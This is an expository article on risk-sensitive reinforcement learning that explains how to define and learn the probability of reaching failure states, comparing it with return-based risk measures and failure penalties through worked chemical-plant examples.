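# Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Estimating the Probability of Reaching Failure States

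## What risk means when some states are failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a numerical score for what happens. Ordinarily the agent tries to maximize its average score, but a way of acting that usually does well may occasionally end in disaster. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning tries to account for this, though researchers disagree about what "risk" should mean. Most measure how far the total score can stray from its average, or how low it can fall. A smaller group defines risk more concretely as the probability that the agent ends up in an unwanted state, such as a crash, a fall or an overflowing tank.

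Geibel (2001) proposed this second meaning in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, and Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) developed it in more detail in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high.

At each time step the agent reads the plant's state x (temperature, pressure and other instrument readings) and takes an action u, such as opening a valve or adding heat. The plant then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on x and u, and the agent receives a reward r, which here is the yield of that step. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The process is a Markov decision process if, given the current state and action, the plant's earlier history doesn't help predict the next state and reward.

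That last condition is easy to break by accident. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a storage tank whose controller receives only the time as input. If the controller has kept the outlet shut for hours, the tank is more likely to overflow, but this can't be inferred from the time alone. The controller needs either the tank level or a record of its own past actions.

The agent's total score is the return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, three hours at 10 tonnes an hour count as 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The value V(x) of a state is the expected return from x under the policy. Q(x, u) is the expected return from x when the agent takes action u first and then follows the policy. The only goal in standard reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest value.

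### Failure states and failure probability

Now suppose that above a certain pressure the vessel bursts. Geibel and Wysotzki collect such failure states (their own term is error states) in a set Φ. Reaching one ends the episode, that is, one run of the task. A second set, Γ, holds the harmless end states, for instance a planned shutdown at the end of a shift, and no state belongs to both. The failure probability of a state x under a policy π is then

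ρ(x) = P(at least one of x₀, x₁, x₂, … lies in Φ, given that x₀ = x).

The risk ρ(x) is 1 if x is a failure state and 0 if x is a harmless end state, where the episode ends without failure. In any other state, it ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on what the agent does from there.

Suppose the plant shuts down after an eight-hour shift, and under one policy it has a 1% chance of bursting in each hour. At the start of the shift, ρ = 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. Halfway through, with four hours left, it is about 3.9%. A cooler policy with an hourly chance of 0.1% lowers ρ at the start to about 0.8%, and neither policy's yield affects these figures.

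The severity of a failure does not affect the risk either. Someone must choose the states in Φ beforehand, and if a cracked pipe and a destroyed building are both included, they count the same. Risk also does not measure success. Some earlier work on planning used "safety" for the probability of reaching a goal, and Geibel and Wysotzki point out that this equals 1 − ρ only if every episode ends in either a goal or a failure. If an agent wanders forever without reaching either, its risk and its safety are both zero.

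### Risk as a property of the return

Most of the field instead defines risk in terms of the return. Because of chance, running one policy many times from the same state produces many different returns, which can be plotted as a histogram. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) introduce the subject this way in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the histogram's mean, while risk measures take some aspect of its shape into account.

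A common way to account for risk is to maximise E(R) − k·Var(R), where k is the weight on variance. The idea comes from Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in the 1950s. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list its weaknesses: variance treats returns above the mean the same as returns below it, and it can understate rare but very severe outcomes. In a closely related approach, exponential utility, the agent maximises (1/β)·log E(e^(βR)). For small β this is roughly E(R) + (β/2)·Var(R), so a negative β penalises variability and a positive β encourages it.

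Worst-case control judges a policy only by its lowest possible return. The survey reprints an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but may return as little as 44 + 2γ, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the average takes the first policy, gaining one unit on average but risking a return 266 units lower. An agent that follows the worst-case criterion takes the second, which seems right. But the criterion gives full weight to events that almost never happen. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, remark that an investment manager who followed it would not invest at all, since prices can always fall.

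Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean return and the worst case. Value at risk at level α is the α-quantile of the return, so for α = 0.05 it is the threshold that marks off the worst 5% of runs. CVaR is the mean return within that worst fraction. It equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and the worst case at α = 0, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) sets out. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explain that CVaR uses a mean because the quantile limits only how often things go badly, not how badly. The same limitation applies to ρ.

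CVaR can also bound probabilities. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots, uses the fact that if CVaR at level α is above zero, the return is zero or less with probability at most α. If a designer could arrange the rewards so that the return was zero or less whenever the robot fell over, keeping CVaR at level α above zero would also keep the probability of falling at or below α, but that is a lot to assume about the rewards.

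Neuneier and Mihatsch changed the learning rule rather than the return. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, after each step the agent adds the reward it has just received to its discounted estimate for the next state, and moves its old estimate for the current state part of the way towards that total. The TD error is the total minus the old estimate. Neuneier and Mihatsch multiply positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, so at κ = 0.5 a negative error counts three times as much as a positive error of the same size. The estimated value of a coin toss for plus or minus 10, which is worth 0 on average, then settles at −5. As κ approaches 1, the rule approaches worst-case control. They tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash as it rose. With κ = 0.9, the learned policy bought the stock in only five of the possible situations,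 and in the worst-case limit it never bought. At milder settings, over 10,000 simulated runs, the method reduced losses without much effect on gains, which is an improvement on penalising variance in general.

These are still the usual candidates. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) lists exponential utility (which it calls entropic risk), value at risk, CVaR, a mean-variance criterion and the worst case as examples of risk measures. Each takes only a random payoff as input.

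### A steady return with a high chance of failure

A small example shows what this leaves out. Suppose the plant makes one batch per episode, and the only reward is the yield in tonnes. A hot policy always produces 10 tonnes, but in one run out of five the vessel bursts just after the batch has left it. A cool policy never bursts the vessel, but it produces either 6 or 14 tonnes, with equal probability.

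| | Hot policy | Cool policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of the return | 0 | 16 |
| Worst case | 10 | 6 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.5 | 10 | 7.35 |
| CVaR at the 10% level | 10 | 6 |
| Value with reweighted TD errors, κ = 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Failure probability ρ | 0.2 | 0 |

The two policies have the same mean return, but the hot policy, which is the one that blows up the plant, scores better on every cautious measure of the return.

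Geibel and Wysotzki found the same thing in a less artificial problem. Their agent controls the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. The reward is highest, at zero, when the outflow is exactly 0.8, and the agent fails if the tank level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. A policy that always sets the outflow to 0.8, regardless of the tank level, gets the best possible return, zero, in every run, so its return has no variance. When they ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on this task, it found that policy, and changing κ made no real difference because the policy had no bad returns to avoid. In a second task, a small grid with failure states along two edges, all policies had the same worst outcome, and heading for the failure states as fast as possible produced no more variance than heading for the goal.

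One may object that these examples are rigged, because the reward leaves out the explosion and so no measure of the reward can detect it. On this view, including the explosion in the reward would solve the problem.

### Why a penalty is not quite a substitute

Penalizing failure helps to some extent. If a burst vessel incurs a penalty of 100, the hot policy's mean return falls from 10 to −10, so even an agent with no special aversion to risk will choose the cool policy. Such penalties are common, and Geibel and Wysotzki accept that an agent trained with one will generally avoid failure. But they object that the user does not learn how likely failure is. With a penalty of 100 and no discounting, a value of 11 might mean a yield of 12 and a failure probability of 1%, or a yield of 20 and a failure probability of 9%.

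A penalty also doesn't let the user set a limit on risk. Geibel and Wysotzki want the user to choose a threshold ω, say 1%, and the agent to earn as much as it can while ρ stays at or below ω. With a penalty of 100 per explosion, every extra tonne of yield justifies one more percentage point of risk, however high the risk already is. Geibel and Wysotzki also think it inappropriate for the return to reflect the cost of an explosion when human lives are affected. This argument seems weaker than the others, since accepting a 1% chance of an explosion is also a judgement about lives, though one that other people can see and dispute.

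Penalties tend to hide the failure rate a designer is accepting. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out what published reward functions for self-driving cars imply about acceptable crash rates. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave a higher score to a drive that ends in a collision halfway to the destination than to never leaving the parking place. They then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score at least as well as staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times their estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game and should be judged less strictly.) It is hard to believe that any of the designers would have chosen such a crash rate as a target.

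One practical reason for a lenient penalty is that an agent that still drives badly may respond to a harsh one by refusing to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves, but that true level must still be determined. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, observes that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own and that the effect of changing it is hard to predict.

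*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the best defence of penalties. It considers deterministic systems in which the user tolerates no failure. The agent can avoid failure forever from some states but not from others. Massiani and colleagues prove that if unavoidable failures always happen within some fixed time, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much as any safe policy can. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm. The penalty may have to be huge if the agent discounts the future heavily. With γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its nominal size.

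The same paper shows a limit of this result. In its example, an agent chooses between staying put, which earns nothing, and a move that earns 1 and then leads to failure. The user accepts a little risk. With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the best policy makes the move with probability 0.1. But the agent does best by always making the move if the penalty for failure is below 10, and by never making it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities from 0 to 1 score the same, so no penalty makes the user's preferred policy the only best one. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks where some risk is allowed, which includes most tasks with any randomness.

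So a well-chosen penalty can often produce the same policy as a limit on ρ. When reward and risk are discounted equally, Geibel and Wysotzki's weighting of reward against risk is equivalent to a penalty of a particular size. Their approach also estimates ρ separately, so the user can see the estimate and compare it with ω.

The central difficulty of this approach is obtaining that estimate. An agent that learns ρ by TD learning, without a model of the plant, has to reach failure states to learn about them. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such agents must visit failure states repeatedly, through car collisions, helicopter crashes or bankruptcies, before they can approximate the risk and begin to avoid it. The rarer the failure, the longer this takes, and in their simulation of a company there were too few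 bankruptcies for the agent to learn ρ.

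## How temporal-difference learning estimates the probability of failure

TD learning estimates an expected sum of rewards, so Geibel and Wysotzki express the failure probability ρ as an expected sum too. They give the agent a second signal alongside the reward, a cost of 0 or 1, defined so that its expected total over an episode is exactly ρ.

### A cost that the agent pays at most once

The construction adds one state, η, to the process. An agent that reaches an end state, whether or not it is a failure state, then moves to η and stays there. The move from a failure state to η has a cost of 1, and all other moves have a cost of 0.

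Now add up the costs of one episode, without discounting, and call the total C. If the episode enters a failure state, the next move goes to η and costs 1. Nothing leads out of η, so no second cost can follow, and C = 1. If the episode never enters a failure state, C = 0. For an episode that starts in state x, the expected total is therefore

E(C) = 1 · P(failure) + 0 · P(no failure) = ρ(x).

Assigning the cost when the agent leaves a failure state, rather than when it enters one, makes the formula hold even for an episode that begins in a failure state. Leaving the cost undiscounted matters more. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure cost of 1 assigned after ten steps would add only 0.35 to the total, so the expected total would no longer equal the probability of failure. The reward can still be discounted, and Geibel had already combined a discounted return with an undiscounted risk.

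### The equation that the risks must satisfy

Because ρ is now an expected total, it obeys a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states one step later. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, derive the mirror image of this equation, for the probability that a robot reaches a target before it violates a constraint. The same argument works for failure. An episode fails from x either because x is already a failure state, or because x is not an end state and the episode fails from the next state, x′. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. Hence

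- ρ(x) = 1 if x is a failure state,
- ρ(x) = 0 if x is a harmless end state,
- ρ(x) = Σ p(x′ | x) ρ(x′) in every other state,

where p(x′ | x) is the probability of moving from x to x′ under the policy. The risk of an ordinary state is thus the average risk of the states that may follow it, weighted by how likely each one is.

Take a vessel that processes one batch per episode. In state 1 the pressure is normal: the batch finishes safely with probability 0.9, and the pressure rises with probability 0.1. In state 2 the pressure is high: it returns to normal with probability 0.8, and the vessel bursts with probability 0.2. The equations are

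ρ(1) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · ρ(2)
ρ(2) = 0.8 · ρ(1) + 0.2 · 1.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives ρ(2) = 0.08 · ρ(2) + 0.2, so ρ(2) = 0.2/0.92 ≈ 0.217 and ρ(1) ≈ 0.0217. Counting gives the same result. If 920 batches start in state 1 and each transition happens exactly as often as expected, the vessel leaves state 1 a thousand times, 900 times to finish and 100 times for state 2. From state 2 it returns 80 times and bursts 20 times, so the probability of bursting is 20/920 ≈ 0.0217.

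Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve such equations directly if there aren't too many states. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on finite-state Markov chains* (2005) treat them as a standard system of linear equations for "absorption probabilities". But the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, so solving large problems directly is impractical. In addition, the operator of a real plant usually doesn't know the transition probabilities and can only observe what happens. Learning ρ from experience avoids both difficulties.

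### Learning from one move at a time

After each move from x to x′, TD learning changes the estimate for x as follows:

ρ(x) ← ρ(x) + α[cost + ρ(x′) − ρ(x)].

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, cost + ρ(x′). Applying the rule literally would mean learning the value of the failure state too. With all estimates at zero and α = 0.1, the first burst would raise only the estimate for "vessel burst", to 0.1, and state 2 would stay at zero until a later burst. This learning is unnecessary because the risk of a failure state is 1 by definition, so it is simpler to fix the estimate at 1 from the start. The target is then 1 after a move into a failure state, 0 after a move into a harmless end state, and ρ(x′) after any other move.

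Suppose the estimated probabilities of failure for states 1 and 2 start at zero. As long as no vessel bursts, every target is zero, so both estimates stay at zero even if the pressure rises and falls dozens of times. A plant with these probabilities has about a one in three chance of getting through its first 50 batches without a burst.

Then a batch goes from state 1 to state 2 and the vessel bursts. The move from 1 to 2 leaves ρ(1) at zero, because ρ(2) is still zero. The burst raises ρ(2) to 0 + 0.1 · (1 − 0) = 0.1. In the next batch the pressure rises again, and the move from 1 to 2 now raises ρ(1) to 0 + 0.1 · (0.1 − 0) = 0.01. The pressure then returns to normal and the batch finishes safely.

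A Monte Carlo method uses the same episodes but updates its estimates only after each episode ends. It then moves the estimate for every state visited in that episode towards the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The comparison below uses the same step size for both methods and counts each state once per episode.

| | TD: ρ(1) | TD: ρ(2) | Monte Carlo: ρ(1) | Monte Carlo: ρ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
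| Before the first burst | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the batch that bursts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Next batch: pressure rises | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pressure returns to normal | 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Batch finishes safely | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Exact answer | 0.0217 | 0.217 | 0.0217 | 0.217 |

After the burst, Monte Carlo immediately raises its estimate for state 1, by far too much. TD raises only its estimate for state 2, and the estimate for state 1 rises when the vessel next moves from 1 to 2. The second batch was a near miss. TD raises the estimate for state 1 as soon as the pressure rises, because the vessel has entered a state already estimated to be dangerous, while Monte Carlo uses only the safe ending and lowers its estimate. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* makes the same point with a drive home. A driver who expected a 30-minute trip and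 is stuck in a jam after 25 minutes, with another 25 to go, can already tell that the first estimate was too low. TD revises that estimate immediately, while Monte Carlo revises it only after the driver gets home.

TD settles around the exact values because its updates there cancel on average. At those values, each burst raises ρ(2) by 0.1 · (1 − 0.217), or about 0.078, and each recovery lowers it by about 0.020, but there are four recoveries for every burst. With a constant step size α, the estimate keeps jumping by about these amounts, so α must shrink over time for the estimate to settle completely.

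In this small example TD has no advantage in the long run. If every batch starts in state 1 and the learner replays its stored episodes until the TD estimates stop changing, ρ(1) equals the number of bursts divided by the number of batches, which is also the plain Monte Carlo average. The two estimates can differ when the vessel can reach state 2 by other routes. Bursts on those routes raise TD's estimate for state 2 and, through it, the estimate for state 1, whereas Monte Carlo's estimate for state 1 uses only episodes that visited state 1. The example does not show how much data this saves when failures are rare. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, note that TD learning that updates after each step converges very slowly if the event takes a long time to occur.

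### What the starting values do

Monte Carlo estimates of risk are also zero before the first failure, but a count of 50 safe batches out of 50 shows that the true risk could still be as high as about 6%. A table of TD estimates doesn't include that count, so a zero may mean that the state is safe, that nobody has visited it, or that the failures haven't happened yet. Even a large count can't prove that a state is perfectly safe. For this reason, when Fontanari and colleagues checked their learned estimates with 4,000 simulated episodes from each test state, they set the standard for a safe state at a 99% chance of success.

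Starting the estimates high is more cautious, but they then fall at different rates in different states. If ρ(1) starts at 0.5, each batch that finishes directly from state 1 lowers the estimate by 10% of its current value, and 30 such batches in a row bring it down to about 0.02. The vessel enters state 2 only about once in nine batches, so the estimate there falls much more slowly. A cautious designer would want roughly this pattern, though the speed of the decline depends on the step size and is little guide to the real danger.

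The learner can also begin with some knowledge of the immediate danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do this for an agent that navigates a simulated city. Hand-written rules supply the probability that the next step is safe, and TD learning estimates the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, will be safe. The target is the probability that the next step is safe multiplied by the estimated probability that the rest of the manoeuvre is safe. In the vessel example, if the operator already knew that state 2 leads to a burst with probability 0.2, the first visit to state 2 would raise its estimated risk from 0 to 0.02 even if no burst occurred. This method requires someone to know the one-step probabilities. In the experiments, the rules were correct and the sensors were free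 of noise.

Their paper also notes that if all the estimates in a table start between 0 and 1, TD updates keep them there, because each update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the target. A neural network with unrestricted output has no such guarantee and could produce a risk estimate of −0.1 or 1.3.

### Finding the least risky policy

To choose between actions, the agent needs the risk of each action. Write ρ(x, u) for the probability of failure if the agent takes action u in state x and follows its policy afterwards:

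ρ(x, u) = Σ p(x′ | x, u)[cost + ρ(x′)].

Suppose the controller has two options at high pressure. The usual valve setting gives the probabilities above, so its risk is 0.217. Emergency cooling returns the pressure to normal with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05. Using it once and then going back to the usual setting has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.0217, or about 0.071. Using it every time the pressure is high lowers ρ(2) to 0.055 and ρ(1) to 0.0055.

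Q-learning finds the second pair of numbers directly. Its update assumes that the agent will take the least risky action from the next state onwards:

ρ(x, u) ← ρ(x, u) + α[cost + min ρ(x′, u′) − ρ(x, u)],

where the minimum runs over the actions u′ available in x′. The agent can learn about the safest policy while following a different one, but it must keep trying every action in every state. To learn that the usual valve setting is worse than emergency cooling, it has to go on using the usual setting at high pressure, and sometimes the vessel will burst.

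Geibel and Wysotzki's full algorithm learns reward and risk together, and the agent breaks ties between equally good actions by choosing the one with the higher expected return. This rule is sensible, but if all risk estimates start at zero and nothing has failed yet, all actions are tied on risk, so an agent meant to minimise risk chooses by return alone. For example, in a plant where the hot setting yields more, the agent will prefer that setting until a failure occurs.

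### Episodes that never end

With a table that has one entry per state and action, Q-learning for risk converges to the right answer if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and every policy is proper, meaning that it reaches an end state with probability 1. Geibel and Wysotzki also give a weaker condition, which allows policies that may run forever if their cost is infinite. This can help when each step also has a cost, but not with risk alone, because the total cost of an episode is then at most 1. *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014), which studies a two-player version of such undiscounted problems, shows why the proof is easier when every policy is proper. The update is then a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates, and this keeps the estimates bounded.

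Without this condition, the trouble is that the Bellman equation no longer has a single solution. Suppose the controller can either hold the vessel at its present pressure indefinitely, with no chance of a burst, or finish the batch, with a 50% chance of a burst. The true risk of holding forever is 0. But the equation for it only says

ρ(hold) = min(ρ(hold), 0.5),

and every number from 0 to 0.5 satisfies this. What Q-learning finds depends on where it starts. If both estimates start at 0, the estimate for holding stays at 0. If it starts at 0.4 and the estimate for finishing starts at 0.5, it stays at 0.4, and if both start at 0.9 it comes down to 0.5 and stops. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, describes this behaviour for a wide class of problems with costs that are never negative. The smallest solution (here 0) is the lowest cost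 over all policies, and the largest (here 0.5) is the lowest cost over policies that end the episode. Value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation over and over, may be drawn to either, depending on its starting values.

The true probability of reaching a state is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) gives an example in which the agent wants to reach the state. One action reaches the goal half the time, and another stays put. A learner can settle on too high a value for staying put, prefer that action, and never reach the goal. With failure states, this mistake is less harmful because the learner overestimates the danger of waiting.

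One way to restore a unique solution is to set the risk to zero in every region that the agent can never leave and that contains no failure state. This requires knowing which regions those are. Xuan (2024) proves in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that a condition of this kind guarantees a unique solution in a closely related problem. Another way is to use a discount factor below 1, which turns the equation for holding into ρ(hold) = γ · min(ρ(hold), 0.5). Zero is then the only solution, but later failures count for less. The simplest case is an episode that must end within a fixed number of steps N. Ascari and colleagues prove, for their safety estimates, that the solution is then unique and that applying the equation N times reaches it from any starting values between 0 and 1.

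Starting the estimates at zero therefore looks better here than it did before the first failure, because in a table it gives harmless loops the right value. A neural network loses this advantage because its outputs don't start at exactly zero and changing one state's estimate changes others. Fontanari and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained a network on falls alone, without discounting or any safe end state, and called a state safe if the chance of a fall was at most 1%. About 24% of the test states were safe by this standard, but the network classed all of them as unsafe. Only the falls supplied a fixed target, so all the estimates drifted towards the value for failure. When the network also learned from runs that reached a finishing line 50 metres along the track, false alarms almost disappeared.

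### When the state leaves out relevant history

All of this assumes a Markov decision process. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank controller that observes only the time violates this assumption for risk but not for reward. Its reward depends only on how far its chosen outflow is from the ideal value, so it can predict its return under a given policy from the time alone. A state description can therefore be adequate for predicting reward but not risk, and a designer who checks only the return would not notice the problem.

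A simplified version of the tank illustrates the problem. In the first hour, the controller either shuts the outlet or opens it, with equal probability. In the second hour, the tank overflows with probability 0.4 if the outlet was shut, and never if it was open. The controller observes only the hour, not the level in the tank. One-step TD learns an average risk of 0.2 for hour 2 and uses it as the estimate for both actions in hour 1, so shutting the outlet and opening it appear equally risky. Monte Carlo estimation follows each episode to its end, so it correctly estimates the hour 1 risks as 0.4 for shutting the outlet and 0 for opening it. Both methods estimate a risk of 0.2 in hour 2, whatever the level in the tank.

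The estimate for hour 2 also changes with the controller's past behaviour. If the controller starts shutting the outlet nine times out of ten, the risk it learns for hour 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.36, although a tank at any given level is as safe as before. This can't happen in a proper Markov decision process, because the risk of a state depends only on future actions.

A gap between the TD and Monte Carlo estimates can be a sign that the agent's observations leave out part of the state. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) prove that one-step TD and Monte Carlo values agree in every Markov decision process, and almost always differ in a broad class of problems with such incomplete observations. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze sees a coloured square at the start that indicates which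 way to turn at a distant junction. TD treats the junction as a single state and predicts that either turn succeeds half the time. Allen and colleagues also trained agents with memory to reduce the gap between the two estimates, and these agents often did much better than agents with a single value network, and never worse. Their experiments used ordinary rewards. The test would be harder to use for failure probabilities, because with only a handful of failures the two estimates will differ by chance.

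Geibel and Wysotzki made the risk well defined again by recording every past outflow. But with 16 time steps and 21 possible outflows, the last decision alone has 21¹⁵ possible histories, far too many for a table, so they used neural networks. Measuring the tank level is much simpler, since one number replaces the whole list of actions. Even the level isn't quite sufficient in their task, because the inflow in one step is strongly correlated with the inflow in the next, and a tank that has been filling quickly is likely to keep doing so. Adding the two previous levels to the state improved the learned policies in many of their settings. They expected a longer history to help further in principle, but each added number also makes the network harder to train.

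## Over what span of time failure is counted

In the two-state example every batch eventually ends, so the probability that the vessel ever bursts is useful. Many machines, such as pumps and walking robots, run indefinitely. If each step carries the same small chance of failure, such a machine will eventually fail. With a chance of 0.001 per step, the probability of having failed is 9.5% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. The failure probability ρ has no time limit, so it equals 1 for such a machine.

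The probability of ever failing can equal 1 for two machines even if one is ten times as reliable as the other. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to earlier methods that learn the probability of staying safe forever. Unless some policy can keep the system safe with certainty, that probability is typically zero in every state, so it can't show which states are safer than others. A risk threshold ω is then also unusable, because no policy meets it.

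The alternatives below all take account of when failure happens.

| | Chance of failure 0.001 per step | Chance of failure 0.0001 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever failing | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of failing within 100 steps | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Probability of failing within 1,000 steps | 0.63 | 0.095 |
| Discounted failure probability, γ = 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.0098 |
| Discounted failure probability, γ = 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
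| Fraction of machines that survive each further step | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

### A fixed horizon

The simplest remedy is to ask for the probability of failure within the next h steps. Write it as ρ_h(x). With no steps left, ρ₀ is 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else. For longer horizons, in any state where the episode is still running,

ρ_h(x) = Σ p(x′ | x) ρ_{h−1}(x′).

In the two-state example, the probability of a burst within one step is 0 from normal pressure and 0.2 from high pressure. From normal pressure, it rises to 0.02 within two steps and 0.0216 within four, already close to its final value of 0.0217.

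*Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) turns this recursion into a learning rule for rewards. The rule updates the estimate for horizon h from the estimate for horizon h − 1, so no estimate is updated from itself. This removes a well-known source of instability in TD learning with neural networks, whose estimates can otherwise drive one another up without limit. However, the learner must store an estimate for every horizon up to h, although a single network with shared weights can hold most of them with little extra memory.

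A fixed horizon suits a task with a known length, such as Geibel and Wysotzki's tank. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the horizon has to move forward with time, as it does in some neural-network safety critics, and the resulting number is easy to misread. If the chance of failure within the next 100 steps must never exceed 1%, a machine that is always exactly at this limit still has a 63% chance of failing at some point in 10,000 steps. Failures beyond the horizon also aren't counted, so a car that will hit a wall in 101 steps has a 100-step risk of zero, even if it's already too late to brake.

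### A discount as a random stopping time

Discounting replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. Suppose that after each step the task stops harmlessly with probability 1 − γ. A failure that would have happened at step t then happens only if the task is still running, which has probability γᵗ. The discounted failure probability is therefore the ordinary probability of failing in a task of random length. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build on this interpretation and stress that limiting such a quantity constrains survival averaged over the random length, not survival at each moment.

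With γ = 0.99 the imagined task lasts about 100 steps on average. For a constant failure chance of 0.001, the discounted probability satisfies

ρ = 0.99 · (0.001 + 0.999 · ρ),

which gives about 0.09, close to the 9.5% for exactly 100 steps. With γ = 0.999 the same machine scores 0.50. Neither figure is wrong, but a threshold of, say, 5% means nothing until the user also states γ. In practice designers often choose γ because it makes learning stable, or because it suits the reward, and not because anyone expects the task to stop after 100 steps.

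If the real task doesn't stop at random, discounting understates its risk. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the equations become

ρ(1) = 0.9 · 0.1 · ρ(2)
ρ(2) = 0.9 · (0.8 · ρ(1) + 0.2).

The estimate for high pressure falls by 11%, from 0.217 to 0.192. The estimate for normal pressure falls by 20%, from 0.0217 to 0.0173, because a burst from there is at least two steps away. This is a drawback in a warning system, because it most understates the danger of the states that leave the most time to act. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its policy with the discounted risk but compares the undiscounted risk with ω, which requires two risk estimates for each state.

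### Undoing the discount

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to remove the bias instead. Their agent must minimize cost while having at least a given probability of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state. Discounting lowers the estimate of that probability, because a run that succeeds after T steps counts as γᵀ instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 200 steps scores 0.13.

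Their remedy is to divide the discounted estimate by a compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over the successful runs from a given state. The result estimates the undiscounted probability. For the plain discounted equation the correction is exact, because the discounted estimate equals the probability of success multiplied by this factor. The same correction works for failures. In the two-state example, the average of 0.9ᵀ over the runs that burst is 0.885 from high pressure and 0.797 from normal pressure. Dividing the discounted estimates, 0.192 and 0.0173, by these averages recovers the undiscounted probabilities, 0.217 and 0.0217.

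The factor doesn't satisfy a Bellman equation of its own, so Pan and colleagues train a network on whole runs. After each successful run, the training target for every state visited is γ raised to the number of steps that remained. They skip failed runs. On FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent slips at random, they compared the estimates with the true probabilities. The estimates were far too low without the factor and much closer with it. In simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the factor also achieved lower costs while still reaching the goal often enough.

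However, the factor did not make up for a lack of learning signal. With the factor in use in both cases, a simulated hopping robot reached its goal in 32% of runs with the plain discounted equation and 94% with a modified equation that also gives graded feedback away from the goal. The correction is only approximate for the modified equation.

Correcting the estimate also means that it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the probability of success. For failure probabilities, less is lost by correcting, because the uncorrected estimate understates the risk. But the correction factor would then have to come from failed runs, and a good policy produces very few of those.

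### The rate at which survival decays

A third approach needs neither a horizon nor a discount. Suppose the vessel starts a new batch as soon as one finishes, so that normal pressure is followed by normal pressure with probability 0.9. Everything else stays the same. The vessel will now burst eventually, and ρ is 1 in both states. The probabilities of surviving a given number of steps still differ:

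| Steps | From normal pressure | From high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.784 |
| 100 | 0.157 | 0.128 |

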